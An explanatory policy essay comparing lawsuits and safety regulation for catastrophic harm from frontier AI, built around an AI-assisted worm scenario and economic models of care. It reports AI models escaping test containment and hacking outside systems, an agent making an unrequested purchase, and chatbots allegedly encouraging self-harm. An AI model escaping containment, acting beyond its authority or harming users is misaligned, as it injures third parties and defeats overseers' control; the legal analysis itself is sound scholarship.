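# Liability and Public Regulation for Catastrophic Risk from Frontier AI: What Courts and Statutes Can Each Do

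## Lawsuits, safety rules and the harms at issue

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models write software, answer medical questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can hurt people if someone misuses a model or it malfunctions. The law has two main ways to make these companies careful. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which victims enforce by suing afterwards. Regulation sets public rules that apply before any harm occurs, which a government agency or an attorney general enforces. Drug makers, airlines and nuclear plants are subject to both. The combination works less well for frontier AI because some of the possible harms are larger than any company could pay for.

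Tort law governs most liability for accidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes a tort as an act or omission that causes a legally recognised harm to persons or property. US tort law is mainly state law, and judges built most of it case by case, although legislatures can change it by statute. It covers new technologies by default, so a victim can sue an AI developer even if no statute mentions AI.

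### A worm and its victim

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from device to device on its own. Older worms exploited a fixed set of flaws and stopped spreading once people patched those flaws, as the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot explains in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*. In June 2026, Papernot's team at the University of Toronto demonstrated a prototype that uses freely available AI models to choose a different attack for each machine. Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* reports that the prototype spread through a closed test network without human help, using computing power from the machines it had infected.

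The following case is adapted from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). A developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards and without checking carefully how criminals might misuse it. A criminal who lacks the skill to write a worm alone builds one with the model's help. The worm reaches the controllers of a bottling plant, among other machines, and burns out the plant's motors. New motors cost $400,000. The criminal has vanished, so the plant's owner sues the developer.

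The natural claim is negligence, which makes a party pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. The owner has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the owner an injury of a kind the courts recognise. Duty should be the easier part, since people and companies generally owe reasonable care to anyone whose person or property their activities foreseeably endanger, with or without a contract. To show breach, the owner would point to the tests and safeguards that the developer skipped. That argument is much stronger if other developers routinely use them or if a safety statute required them. Burnt-out motors clearly count as an injury, but a café that only had no bottles to sell that week has a weaker claim, because courts have been reluctant to compensate pure economic losses, such as lost revenue, in negligence cases.

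The owner could well lose on causation. The owner must show that the damage would not have happened without the breach. If the missing safeguard would not have stopped the criminal, or if a rival's model would have served just as well, the claim probably fails. The link between the breach and the damage must also be direct enough, which usually means that the developer could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Here a criminal damaged the plant, and courts tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues find it plausible that many courts would let such a suit proceed, partly because AI companies acknowledge that serious misuse is possible. They add that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, and that states may well divide over AI in the same way.

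They also describe a scenario with no criminal, in which researchers testing a model ask it to write a worm and the worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment. The owner's case is then simpler because the carelessness and the escape both happened inside one firm. Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a similar incident from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model got out of a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database.

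Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution, though the victim still has to prove injury and causation. Courts apply one form of it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. In deciding whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Training and releasing frontier models could conceivably qualify. But courts seldom add to the list, and they usually decline to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession. That limit would matter most for a model whose files anyone can download and run.

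Product liability is a separate set of rules for commercial sellers. The owner would have to show that the developer sells such products in the course of business, that this one was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the damage. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains what "defective" can mean. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its blueprint, as when a single soda bottle has a hairline crack and explodes, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A product has a design defect if the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that users would not notice for themselves. Weak safeguards are present in every copy of a model, so they look like a design defect, and for design defects most courts have the jury weigh the product's benefits against its risks. That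 test is fairly close to negligence, even though product liability is called "strict".

The plant would not need to have bought anything from the developer to sue. Since *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case about a car, even an injured pedestrian can sue the manufacturer of a defective vehicle. But an AI model may not count as a product. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. A ruling that AI models are products would still not help victims of the worm that escaped during testing, because the developer had not yet sold anything.

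An owner who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the loss as far as money can. For the motors, that is $400,000. An injured person can also recover for pain and suffering, which is much harder to value in money. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant. Law professor Gabriel Weil, in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, gives the current threshold for these as malice or recklessness, so a merely careless developer would not owe them. The US Constitution also limits how large punitive damages may be in proportion to the compensation. The great majority of viable tort claims settle before a verdict, and the rest can take years to reach a final judgment.

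### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

The owner of the plant cannot sue until the motors have burnt out, but a regulator can act before any damage occurs. A legislature passes a statute, often leaving an agency to fill in the details, and the rule binds every company it covers from the day it takes effect. Lawsuits also depend on scattered private parties deciding to bring them, whereas a public authority enforces a safety standard centrally and can start a case without an injured person.

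Some safety rules only require developers to disclose information. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed into law in late 2025, as requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. A framework might reveal whether the developer in the worm case tests its models for hacking ability, but publishing it would not by itself oblige the developer to run the tests. To impose such a duty, a legislature has to require the precaution itself, for instance by ordering every frontier developer to test for hacking ability before release, or to guard a model's files against theft, regardless of how the company judges the risk.

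Approval before release is stricter still, because a company can't release its product until an official agrees. American drug makers, for example, submit clinical trial evidence to the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews a drug's safety before anyone can sell it. A licensing regime for frontier AI would put developers in a similar position.

Governments usually enforce all of these duties with fines. A developer that breaks a rule can owe a fine even if no worm ever appears. If a worm does damage the bottling plant, the fine goes to the government, and the plant's owner still has to sue for compensation.

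The division between "before" and "after" is imperfect. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, and the threat of a lawsuit can change what a company does long before anyone sues. Curl and Rozenshtein point out a more practical difference, which is who pays first. Developers bear the initial cost of complying with rules and typically pass it on to their customers. When the law relies on lawsuits, victims bear the initial cost and then have to seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain.

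### Who gains and who bears the risk

Lawsuits and safety rules both address what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. The price a customer pays for access to a model reflects what the model is worth to the customer and what it costs the developer to run, but not the risk to the bottling plant. The developer keeps the revenue from a successful release, but if the release goes badly, much of the loss falls on a stranger who had no say in it. Dissatisfied customers can switch to another developer, but the plant's owner isn't a customer and can't apply that pressure.

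Weil compares an AI developer to a commuter. Someone choosing between walking and driving to work weighs the time, expense and exercise fairly sensibly, because they bear all of these themselves. The exhaust fumes are easy to ignore because they mostly affect other people. Similarly, a developer can be rational and still take more risk than the public would accept. Liability is meant to correct this by making the developer pay for harm afterwards, and regulation by prescribing its conduct beforehand. Economists have modelled when each works better.

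Externalities can also be good. A model that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases, or helps engineers find security holes before criminals do, benefits many people who pay the developer nothing. Ramakrishnan gives these benefits a lot of weight. They are a reason for some caution, because a rule that charges a developer for every harm, while the developer collects only part of the benefit, may discourage releases that would have done more good than harm.

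### From a $31 purchase to a bankrupt developer

The harms at issue vary enormously in size. In one of the smaller cases, Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on websites, bought eggs for $31 with its user's credit card, without any instruction that might warrant the purchase, and few people would go to court over that amount.

Far graver harms to users have already produced lawsuits. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged him and that the company had rushed it to market over the objections of safety staff. In January 2026 Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google agreed to settle five cases over harm to teenagers. People other than the user can also be harmed. Another suit against OpenAI alleges that a chatbot fed a man's delusions about his mother, whom he then killed. Although no payment makes up for a death, these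 are ordinary harms for the purposes of liability, meaning harms small enough for a normal lawsuit to compensate. Each case has an identifiable victim and a defendant with the money to pay.

Victims may be unable to recover even modest losses from a developer that can afford to pay. According to Ramakrishnan, if a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer has no remedy under existing negligence law because the loss is purely economic. Election interference may also cause no physical injury or property damage for anyone to sue over.

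Suppose next that the worm does $1 billion of damage. Statutes begin to treat harm as catastrophic at about this level, for example at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. There may still be enough money to compensate the victims, since Weil puts the upper limit of existing liability insurance at around $10 billion, but it would be hard to get it to them. There may be thousands of victims in dozens of states, many with losses too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and some will never learn that AI was involved. Judges also sometimes restrict a company's liability for very large harms on the ground that it would be "enormous" or "indeterminate".

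The damages from a catastrophe could exceed what a developer and its insurers can pay. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule. Courts tend to use somewhat lower figures, but the agencies' figure is good enough for a rough calculation. At that value, a $10 billion insurance policy would cover 1,000 deaths, while a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. A company that cannot pay an award in full out of its assets and insurance is called judgment-proof, and its victims have to share whatever is left in bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan expects the worst cases of misuse or malfunction to bankrupt even the richest developers.

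It is uncertain how large a harm can be before full compensation becomes impossible, but the limit is much lower for a start-up than for a technology giant. In his paper, Weil assumed that harms of up to $1 trillion might be insurable, a hundred times what he says current policies cover, and he told AXRP that the figure remains an open question. Even with enough money, compensation would be impossible if a disaster stopped the courts from working or caused human extinction.

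The prospect of a lawsuit therefore affects a developer quite differently depending on the size of the harm. A legislature that wants frontier developers to be careful must determine which harms it can leave to the courts, which need statutes, and which need both.

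## How lawsuits and rules each produce care, and why a mix can do better

Economists judge accident law by the sum of what people spend on precautions and the harm that happens anyway. The best law makes this total as small as possible. It allows some accidents, because beyond some point another million dollars of precautions prevents less than a million dollars of harm. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identified four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules do better by this measure: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

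Liability works well when people fell trees in their own backyards. They know better than any official whether a tree might hit the neighbour's garage, they can usually pay for the garage, and the neighbour will know whom to sue. Liability works less well for a dam collapse, which can cost more than the dam's owner has, or for lung cancer, because a patient may never find out whether the workplace was to blame. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, uses examples like these to argue that societies have divided the work between courts and regulators fairly sensibly, though only very approximately. A frontier AI developer, like the tree owner, knows more about the risks it creates than officials do, but like the dam owner, it could cause more damage than it can pay for.

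### Shavell's four determinants and the frontier developer

Under liability, a developer decides for itself which precautions are worth their cost, so the decision can draw on knowledge that only the company has. Strict liability requires the state to know the least because, as Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, a court only has to measure the harm after it has happened, whereas a regulator, or a court in a negligence case, has to work out what the right precaution would have been. Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, thinks AI companies probably know better than officials which precautions are available and what it would cost to build them into their code.

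This advantage is narrower for catastrophic risks. A developer knows how it trained a model and how the model performed in tests, but it may know much less than an intelligence agency about who is trying to build a biological weapon. It also sees only its own incidents, while a regulator could collect reports from every company.

Shavell gives a numerical example in which only the injurer knows one part of the harm from an accident and only the regulator knows another. The regulator's part may be $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and injurers assume the average. With liability also in force, the regulator should require $70 of care if that part is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. If it is zero, the regulator should require nothing, because injurers are already more careful than the true risk warrants. The argument assumes that the regulator cannot tell injurers what it knows, perhaps because the information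 is too technical. Frontier developers employ technical experts, so for them the argument applies mainly to information that a government has to keep secret.

The ability to pay matters because no one can lose more than they have. In Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*, an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that leads to $100,000 of liability exactly like one that leads to $30,000. As a result, the injurer takes too little care and engages too readily in the dangerous activity. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it stands to lose only the $100 million. For an AI developer, the equivalent decision is whether to train or release a dangerous model at all. Limited assets also make voluntary insurance a poor bargain, because seven-tenths of the premium on a full $100,000 policy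 would cover losses that the injurer with $30,000 would never have paid.

The chance of being sued affects the calculation in much the same way. A company that expects only half of its victims to sue and win will count each dollar of harm as 50 cents. Suits are less likely when losses are scattered and hard to trace, as with the worm, or when the harm takes years to appear. The standard economic correction is to multiply the damages. If an injurer pays only half the time, a court can double the award so that the expected payment equals the harm. The correction fails once the multiplied award exceeds what the injurer owns.

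Liability is usually cheaper to administer, because courts examine a company's conduct only after something has gone wrong. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) gives the example of restaurant sprinklers that cut the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. If checking for sprinklers costs $500, a regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each, while a court checks only the 1% that still catch fire, at an average cost of $5 per restaurant.

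This advantage counts for less with frontier AI, because there are few developers to inspect and even an expensive inspection costs far less than a billion-dollar accident. Sarel expects AI regulation to be especially costly for other reasons: companies can move their servers abroad, governments may leave regulation to one another, and rules burden firms that are already careful.

Sarel concludes that information, ability to pay and administrative cost tend to favour liability for ChatGPT, and that only the difficulty of bringing suits favours regulation. But his running example is a lawyer whose client suffers because of a false answer, a loss that OpenAI could easily pay for. He says that which approach ability to pay favours depends on the case. For a catastrophe, it favours regulation, and the company's better information, which favours liability, may not outweigh that.

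### One standard for two different firms

Shavell turned these considerations into a formal model. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society wants each firm to choose the *x* that minimises

*x + p(x)h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Let *q* be the probability that victims sue successfully and *A* the firm's assets. A firm under strict liability instead minimises

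*x + p(x) · q · min(h, A)*,

because it pays only if it loses a suit, and then pays the harm or everything it owns, whichever is smaller. If suits always succeed and the firm can cover the harm, the two expressions are identical and liability alone produces ideal care. Otherwise the firm spends too little.

A regulator can order a firm to spend more on care, and the order binds even if the firm is poor. But in Shavell's model, the regulator knows only how *h* is distributed among firms, not each firm's *h*, so it has to impose one standard on all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that would suit a firm of average risk, which is too high for safer firms and too low for riskier ones.

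In this example, which uses invented figures, two developers each have $50 billion in assets, and half of all suits succeed. An accident at the safer firm would do $10 billion of harm, and one at the riskier firm $40 billion. If a firm spends *x* million dollars on care, its probability of an accident is 0.02/(1 + *x*). A firm that spends nothing runs a 2% risk. The first million halves that risk, and each further million reduces it by less.

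| Amounts in $ millions | Safer firm's spending | Riskier firm's spending | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 9.0 | 19.0 | 88.0 |
| One standard alone | 21.4 | 21.4 | 87.4 |
| Both together | 13.1 | 19.0 | 86.3 |
| Ideal | 13.1 | 27.3 | 82.9 |

Under liability alone, both firms spend about a third less than they should. The single standard alone brings the riskier firm closer to its ideal but makes the safer one waste more than $8 million. If firms also face lawsuits, the regulator can lower the standard to $13.1 million, the ideal amount for the safer firm. The riskier firm still spends $19 million because it has more to lose in court. The total cost is lower than under either liability or the standard alone.

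The saving depends on the riskier firm remaining liable after it meets the standard. If compliance were a complete defence in court, the firm would cut its spending to $13.1 million and the total would rise to about $97 million, which is worse than having no standard at all. A low standard is therefore safe only as a minimum that leaves firms liable. Sarel also warns that a regulator who assumes lawsuits already deter companies may neglect its own job.

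How low the standard should be depends on how well liability works. In Shavell's example, potential harms range from $10,000 to $100,000, and a regulator acting without liability should require $86.12 of care. If injurers have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, the standard can fall to $70, and it affects only those who could do less than about $13,000 of harm. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of suit, the standard should be $76. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, it returns to $86.12, the same as under regulation alone, because liability is then too weak to induce anyone to exceed the standard.

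### When the harm reaches $1 trillion

Catastrophic AI risk shifts the result of the two-firm illustration in the same direction. Suppose an accident at the riskier firm would do $1 trillion of harm instead of $40 billion, and nothing else changes. The firm should now spend about $140 million on care. Liability induces it to spend about $21 million, barely more than before, because it can lose no more than the $50 billion it has. Even if every suit succeeded, it would spend only about $31 million.

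The best single standard rises to about $100 million of care, which is far more than the $13 million the safer firm needs and still less than the riskier firm needs. Even so, it reduces the total social cost to $400 million, compared with $945 million under liability alone. If the regulator could tell the firms apart and give each its own standard, the total would fall to $309 million. This gives a legislature reason to look for a visible sign of danger, such as the computing power used in training, and base its standards on that.

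Adding liability to the $100 million standard changes nothing in this model, because fear of a lawsuit would not make either firm spend more than about $21 million. The regulator does better by directly requiring any precaution it can specify and check. Liability can still give firms a reason to take precautions that no rule mentions. Shavell notes that a fire code may list hundreds of requirements and still not cover paper decorations hung too close to a halogen lamp, a hazard that a court would consider if the decorations caught fire. The equivalent at an AI company might be an engineer investigating a strange test result when no regulation required it.

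Even this incentive is weak when the harm is very large. After the riskier firm has spent the required $100 million, its remaining risk of an accident is about 1 in 5,000. Suppose an engineer proposes an unlisted precaution that would halve that risk. The precaution would be worth about $100 million to society but only about $2.5 million to the firm, which would lose an average of $25 billion in an accident. The firm would therefore reject it at a cost of $5 million.

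A regulator can deter violations even by a firm whose assets could not cover the harm it might cause, because a fine only has to make breaking the rule more expensive than obeying it. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, a fine of just over $1 billion is enough to enforce a requirement that costs $100 million to meet, and a firm with $50 billion can pay that.

A tax on risk would work on a similar principle. Shavell describes a firm with $100,000 in assets whose pollution has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage. The firm could not pay $1 million, but it could pay a tax of $10,000, the expected harm. A developer with $50 billion could likewise afford a tax on a small chance of a $1 trillion accident. But the government would have to estimate that chance, and any estimate for frontier AI would be hard to defend.

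### When a developer cannot predict the court

The model above uses strict liability, under which extra care only makes an accident less likely. A negligence rule gives a firm a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so can also free it from paying for an accident that still happens. Shavell shows that a firm may therefore take proper care under negligence even if its assets fall somewhat short of the harm.

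In the original illustration, with harms of $10 billion and $40 billion, a perfectly informed court would need no help from a regulator. It would require the ideal $27.3 million of care from the riskier firm. The firm would comply, because defying the court would cost it at least $39 million ($19 million of care plus $20 million in expected damages). The safer firm would also comply, and the total cost would be the ideal $82.9 million.

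This no longer works when the harm is $1 trillion. Meeting the court's standard would cost the riskier firm $140 million, while being negligent would have a total expected cost of about $44 million, so the firm would choose to be negligent unless it had roughly $500 billion in assets. Negligence liability also does little to limit how often a company does something dangerous. A careful firm owes nothing for the risk that remains, so it may train or release more models than it would if it had to pay for that risk.

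The other weakness, which affects even the richest firms, is that no one can be sure in advance how much care a court will demand. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson 1990) models this uncertainty, leaving out bankruptcy and the chance of escaping a lawsuit in order to isolate it. The firm in the model knows roughly what courts will require, and its guess is correct on average. Extra care saves the firm money by reducing the expected harm and by improving its chances of persuading the court that it was careful enough.

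Uncertainty about how much care a court will demand can make a firm spend too much or too little, even when the average demand equals the ideal. Take the riskier firm again, with $40 billion of potential harm and an ideal level of care of $27.3 million, and suppose that it can pay in full and that victims always sue. If it thinks a court is equally likely to demand $25 million or $29.6 million, it will spend $29.6 million, because spending a little more removes all risk of liability. If the two possibilities are $10 million and $44.6 million, removing all risk costs too much, so the firm does best to spend $19 million and accept that it will be liable if the court demands the higher amount.

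Kolstad and colleagues cite genetic engineering as a new technology whose standard of care is very uncertain. Frontier AI looks similar today, since courts have rarely had to decide what reasonable care in training or releasing a model involves. Their economic model would then predict that developers take too little care, unless they expect juries to be unusually harsh.

A minimum safety standard helps when firms would otherwise take too little care. It forces them up to the minimum, and in the model it often leads them to spend more than the rule requires. Firms conclude that no court will accept less than the minimum, so they raise their estimate of what a court might demand. The best minimum is therefore generally lower than the ideal level of care. If firms were already too careful, the same standard would make matters worse.

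*On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz 2000) points out a gap in this argument. In Kolstad and colleagues' model, the regulator could always achieve ideal care by ordering it directly, so the model gives no reason to keep liability. This criticism is fair of the model but less so of its use for AI policy, where liability already exists and the practical question is whether to add rules. A comment by Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completes the proof that the uncertainty leads to the wrong level of care.

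### Rich firms and poor ones

Schmitz also objects that Shavell's case for using both instruments relies on some injurers escaping suit and courts doing nothing to correct for it. Schmitz proves that if all injurers are equally wealthy and courts multiply damages to make up for the missing suits, combining liability and regulation never helps. Either liability or regulation alone is enough, depending on how wealthy the injurers are.

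The two-firm example shows this. Suppose the harms are $10 billion and $40 billion, half of all suits succeed, and courts double the damages. The safer firm then spends the ideal $13.1 million. The riskier firm cannot pay the full $80 billion award, but it raises its spending to $21.4 million. The total social cost is $84.4 million, lower than the $86.3 million under liability and regulation together without doubled damages, and no uniform standard can reduce it further.

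US courts could not easily do this, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and a developer can escape a suit without having shown either. The result is still a useful warning that some arguments for regulation are really arguments for improving lawsuits.

Schmitz finds that combining liability with a safety standard can be best when injurers differ in wealth and enough of them are poor. A start-up added to the illustration could also do $10 billion of harm but has only $1 billion in assets. Even with doubled damages, it spends about $2 million on care when it should spend $13.1 million. Liability alone leaves a total cost of $149.8 million for the three firms. The best single standard without liability, $19 million of care per firm, lowers the total to $117 million. Combining liability with a $13.1 million standard lowers it to $111.7 million, because the standard makes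 the start-up spend what it should and the threat of a lawsuit makes the riskier of the two large firms spend more than the standard requires.

The enormous differences in wealth among AI companies are probably the more durable reason for having both liability and regulation, since they would persist even if courts became much better at handling AI cases. They also complicate the case for statutes that exempt companies with low revenue. A small company's models may well be less dangerous, which would justify lighter rules. But if a poor company and a rich one could do equal harm, the poor one needs a rule more, because it has less to lose in court. Schmitz notes that a regulator able to set standards by wealth could regulate only the poor firms and leave the rich ones to the courts, although this might violate equal treatment under the law.

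Another argument for combining liability and regulation applies to harms that money cannot fully repair. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers accidents in which victims can influence their exposure to a risk but are only partly compensated, as with death or serious injury. Negligence liability alone then gives the wrong incentives, and a mix may be best. The argument applies better to a user who relies on a chatbot's medical advice than to a bystander in an AI catastrophe, who could do little to avoid it.

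### Rivals, surprises and the survival of the courts

The models by Shavell and Schmitz treat each firm in isolation, and Schmitz explicitly assumes that one injurer's precautions do not affect another's risk. Frontier developers compete, however, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If this makes each dollar of care cost the riskier firm two dollars, liability in the original illustration would induce it to spend $13.1 million on care instead of $19 million. A rule that binds all the competitors removes much of this extra cost, because none of them can gain customers by skipping the test. The rule does not help against rivals in countries where it has no force. Competition could also favour safety if customers could recognise it and were willing to pay for it.

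The models also leave out learning. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows how effective each level of spending is and how potential harms are distributed, and neither changes over time. For frontier AI, nobody knows *p(x)*, and a precaution that works on one model may fail on the next. A rule that lists today's precautions could become obsolete, and it gives companies little reason to look for better ones. Liability rewards companies for finding better precautions, in proportion to what they stand to lose. However, courts learn mainly from harm that has already happened, while a regulator can also learn from tests and failed attacks. Those sources are better when even one occurrence of a harm would be unacceptable.

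Finally, Shavell assumes that the probability of a successful suit stays the same however large the harm. That probability must fall for the worst outcomes, and it would be zero if a disaster destroyed the courts or killed everyone. A firm in his model would then spend nothing on preventing such a disaster, whatever its assets, and multiplying damages would not change this. The model leaves out other reasons executives have to prevent one, such as their own survival, but those reasons do not depend on tort law. A safety rule avoids this problem because an inspector can enforce it before a disaster happens, though someone must know which precautions to require.

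## Where lawsuits fail when the harm is catastrophic

Shavell's model represents the courts by one number, the probability that victims sue and win. After a catastrophe, that probability depends on several legal questions, and victims can lose on any of them.

Suppose the worm from the bottling plant also gets into hospitals and electricity networks in 30 states, where it kills 200 people and causes $20 billion in damage. The developer has $50 billion in assets and could compensate everyone, so if the victims get nothing, it will be because their lawsuits failed.

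### Tracing the worm to a model

Investigators would have good reason to examine a worm that had killed 200 people closely, but they would still have to connect it to one developer's model. The developer may have a record of the criminal's requests if the criminal used its online service, but it has none if the criminal downloaded the model's files and ran them on a private computer.

A developer that publishes its model's files can no longer monitor misuse, and it also becomes harder to sue. As Ramakrishnan points out, this rewards the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets that incentive, because a jury could decide that publishing the files without good reason was itself careless.

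Courts have sometimes helped victims who could not identify the company responsible. Many women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy developed illnesses years later, when they could no longer tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. A legislature could extend that rule to AI, but it would fit badly. The DES makers sold much the same drug, so market share reasonably measured the harm each had done. AI models differ in their safeguards, so a careful developer with many customers would end up paying for harm done by a careless one with few. Requiring developers to keep usage records would help more, though only for models they host themselves. Once a model's files are public, the law can do little to make them traceable, so any precaution has to come before release.

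Someone other than the developer may also have fine-tuned the model before the criminal used it. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a particular purpose, and it can weaken safeguards as well as add skills. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university a copy of its model to fine-tune for diagnosing rare diseases. If careless fine-tuning leads to a wrong diagnosis, the university may be liable, but the developer shouldn't be unless it had reason to distrust the university. That seems fair when one patient is harmed. In the worm case, however, the fine-tuner might be a hobbyist who can't pay the victims, and they might have no claim against the developer, which could pay.

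The user's own conduct further complicates a lawsuit but need not defeat it. Lawfare notes that some courts have let product liability claims against social media platforms proceed even though users' behaviour contributed to the harm. Legislation could specify how developers, fine-tuners and users should share the damages.

### Would more care have prevented the attack?

Victims who have identified the model still face the same causation problem as the bottling plant's owner. If the developer skipped a test for hacking ability, the victims have to prove that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have held the model back or improved its safeguards. Weil has argued that the opacity of AI models makes this so difficult that developers should face strict liability.

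Ramakrishnan thinks this underestimates how flexible judges can be. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, victims can rarely prove that they would have obeyed a warning, so many courts presume that they would have. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Courts are especially lenient about proof of causation when the defendant behaved badly. In one case, a sailor fell into the sea, and the captain did not search for him because nobody on board had seen him for over five hours. No one could show that a search would have saved the man, but an appeals court awarded full damages.

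These precedents would probably allow the worm's victims to reach a jury if the developer had skipped a test that all its rivals run. They would help the victims less if the developer had run most of the usual tests and neglected one. The developer could also still argue that the criminal could have used a rival's model instead, a defence that becomes more plausible as more models gain dangerous abilities. A statute could fix much of this by making a careless developer prove that its lapse made no difference.

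### A criminal in the middle

The developer's lawyers would next argue that the criminal's attack was an intervening cause, meaning a later act that breaks the legal link between the developer's carelessness and the damage. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, report that most American courts now reject this defence if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. But "foreseeable" can be read broadly or narrowly, and some courts in practice require the misuse to have been especially easy to foresee.

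Developers' own publications can make it hard for them to argue that a misuse was unforeseeable. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, so the company would have difficulty making that argument if someone used the model to make a pathogen. But the RAND primer notes that courts may be less willing to find a harm foreseeable if nothing like it has happened before, as is the case with many of the worst AI risks.

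Courts have been more receptive to claims when a criminal steals something dangerous from the defendant. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court recognised that whoever possesses anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and use in a killing. By analogy, the worm's victims would have a better claim if the criminal had stolen the model from poorly secured servers than if the criminal had opened an account.

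Liability for misuse is difficult to assign because useful abilities also help criminals. Ramakrishnan describes a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that sends emails so efficiently that a criminal can spread malware to more computers. It would be odd to hold the developer liable in either case just because its model helped. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, goes further and would limit liability to specific applications built for customers, excluding the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for misuse indefensible, but does not try to say exactly how far liability should extend.

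When a model breaks into a system on its own, no criminal is involved between the developer and the victim. The OpenAI escape of July 2026 was one such case, and Scarcella and Merken (2026) report in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies and that a Meta model breached another during cybersecurity testing. After these incidents, developers will find it much harder to call such an escape unforeseeable. California's Assembly Bill 316 also prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though victims there must still prove negligence and causation.

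Legislatures can fix most of the misuse problem. A statute could name the kinds of misuse developers must guard against, so judges would not have to decide afterwards whether a company should have foreseen them.

### Too many victims and too little time

Judges sometimes end a case before a jury hears it by deciding that the defendant owed no duty of care to a whole category of people. Accepted reasons include that liability would have intolerable consequences for the community and that the number of possible claims would be indeterminate. Both arguments become stronger as the number of victims grows. A judge who would let the bottling plant sue might hesitate to let every business that lost power because of the worm do the same. A legislature could prevent this by stating that the duty extends to everyone whom an attack physically harms, though it could not make a company pay more than it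 has.

Victims whose suits survive this stage may wait years or, as van der Merwe and colleagues warn, even decades for a final judgment. With victims in 30 states, many separate suits are likely, and which state's law applies depends partly on where the harm occurred. Many would probably settle. That may be good for the victims, but settlements create no precedents, so the next developer learns little about what the law requires. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a project in October 2024 to identify principles for AI liability. Such principles can guide courts but don't bind them.

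The delay has some safety benefit, since the prospect of years in court can frighten a company into being careful. But Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that expects to lose more than it owns might gamble while the case is pending. Further losses would make no difference to a company already heading for bankruptcy, but a big enough success might save it. For a frontier developer, the obvious gamble would be to rush out a more powerful model.

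A statute could define reasonable care in advance, so companies would not have to wait for a court to set a precedent. But a legislature that does this is already writing safety standards, and it may as well let an agency enforce them before a catastrophe happens.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Strict liability would help victims who cannot prove carelessness. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarises Weil's position, lists the requirement to prove negligence as one of two main failings of current law. Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the basis of AI liability, mainly because developers do not collect all the benefits of their models. If a developer had to pay whenever someone harmed themselves with accurate information about medicine doses, it would make its model refuse far too many innocent questions. Under negligence, the developer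 could argue that answering was justified.

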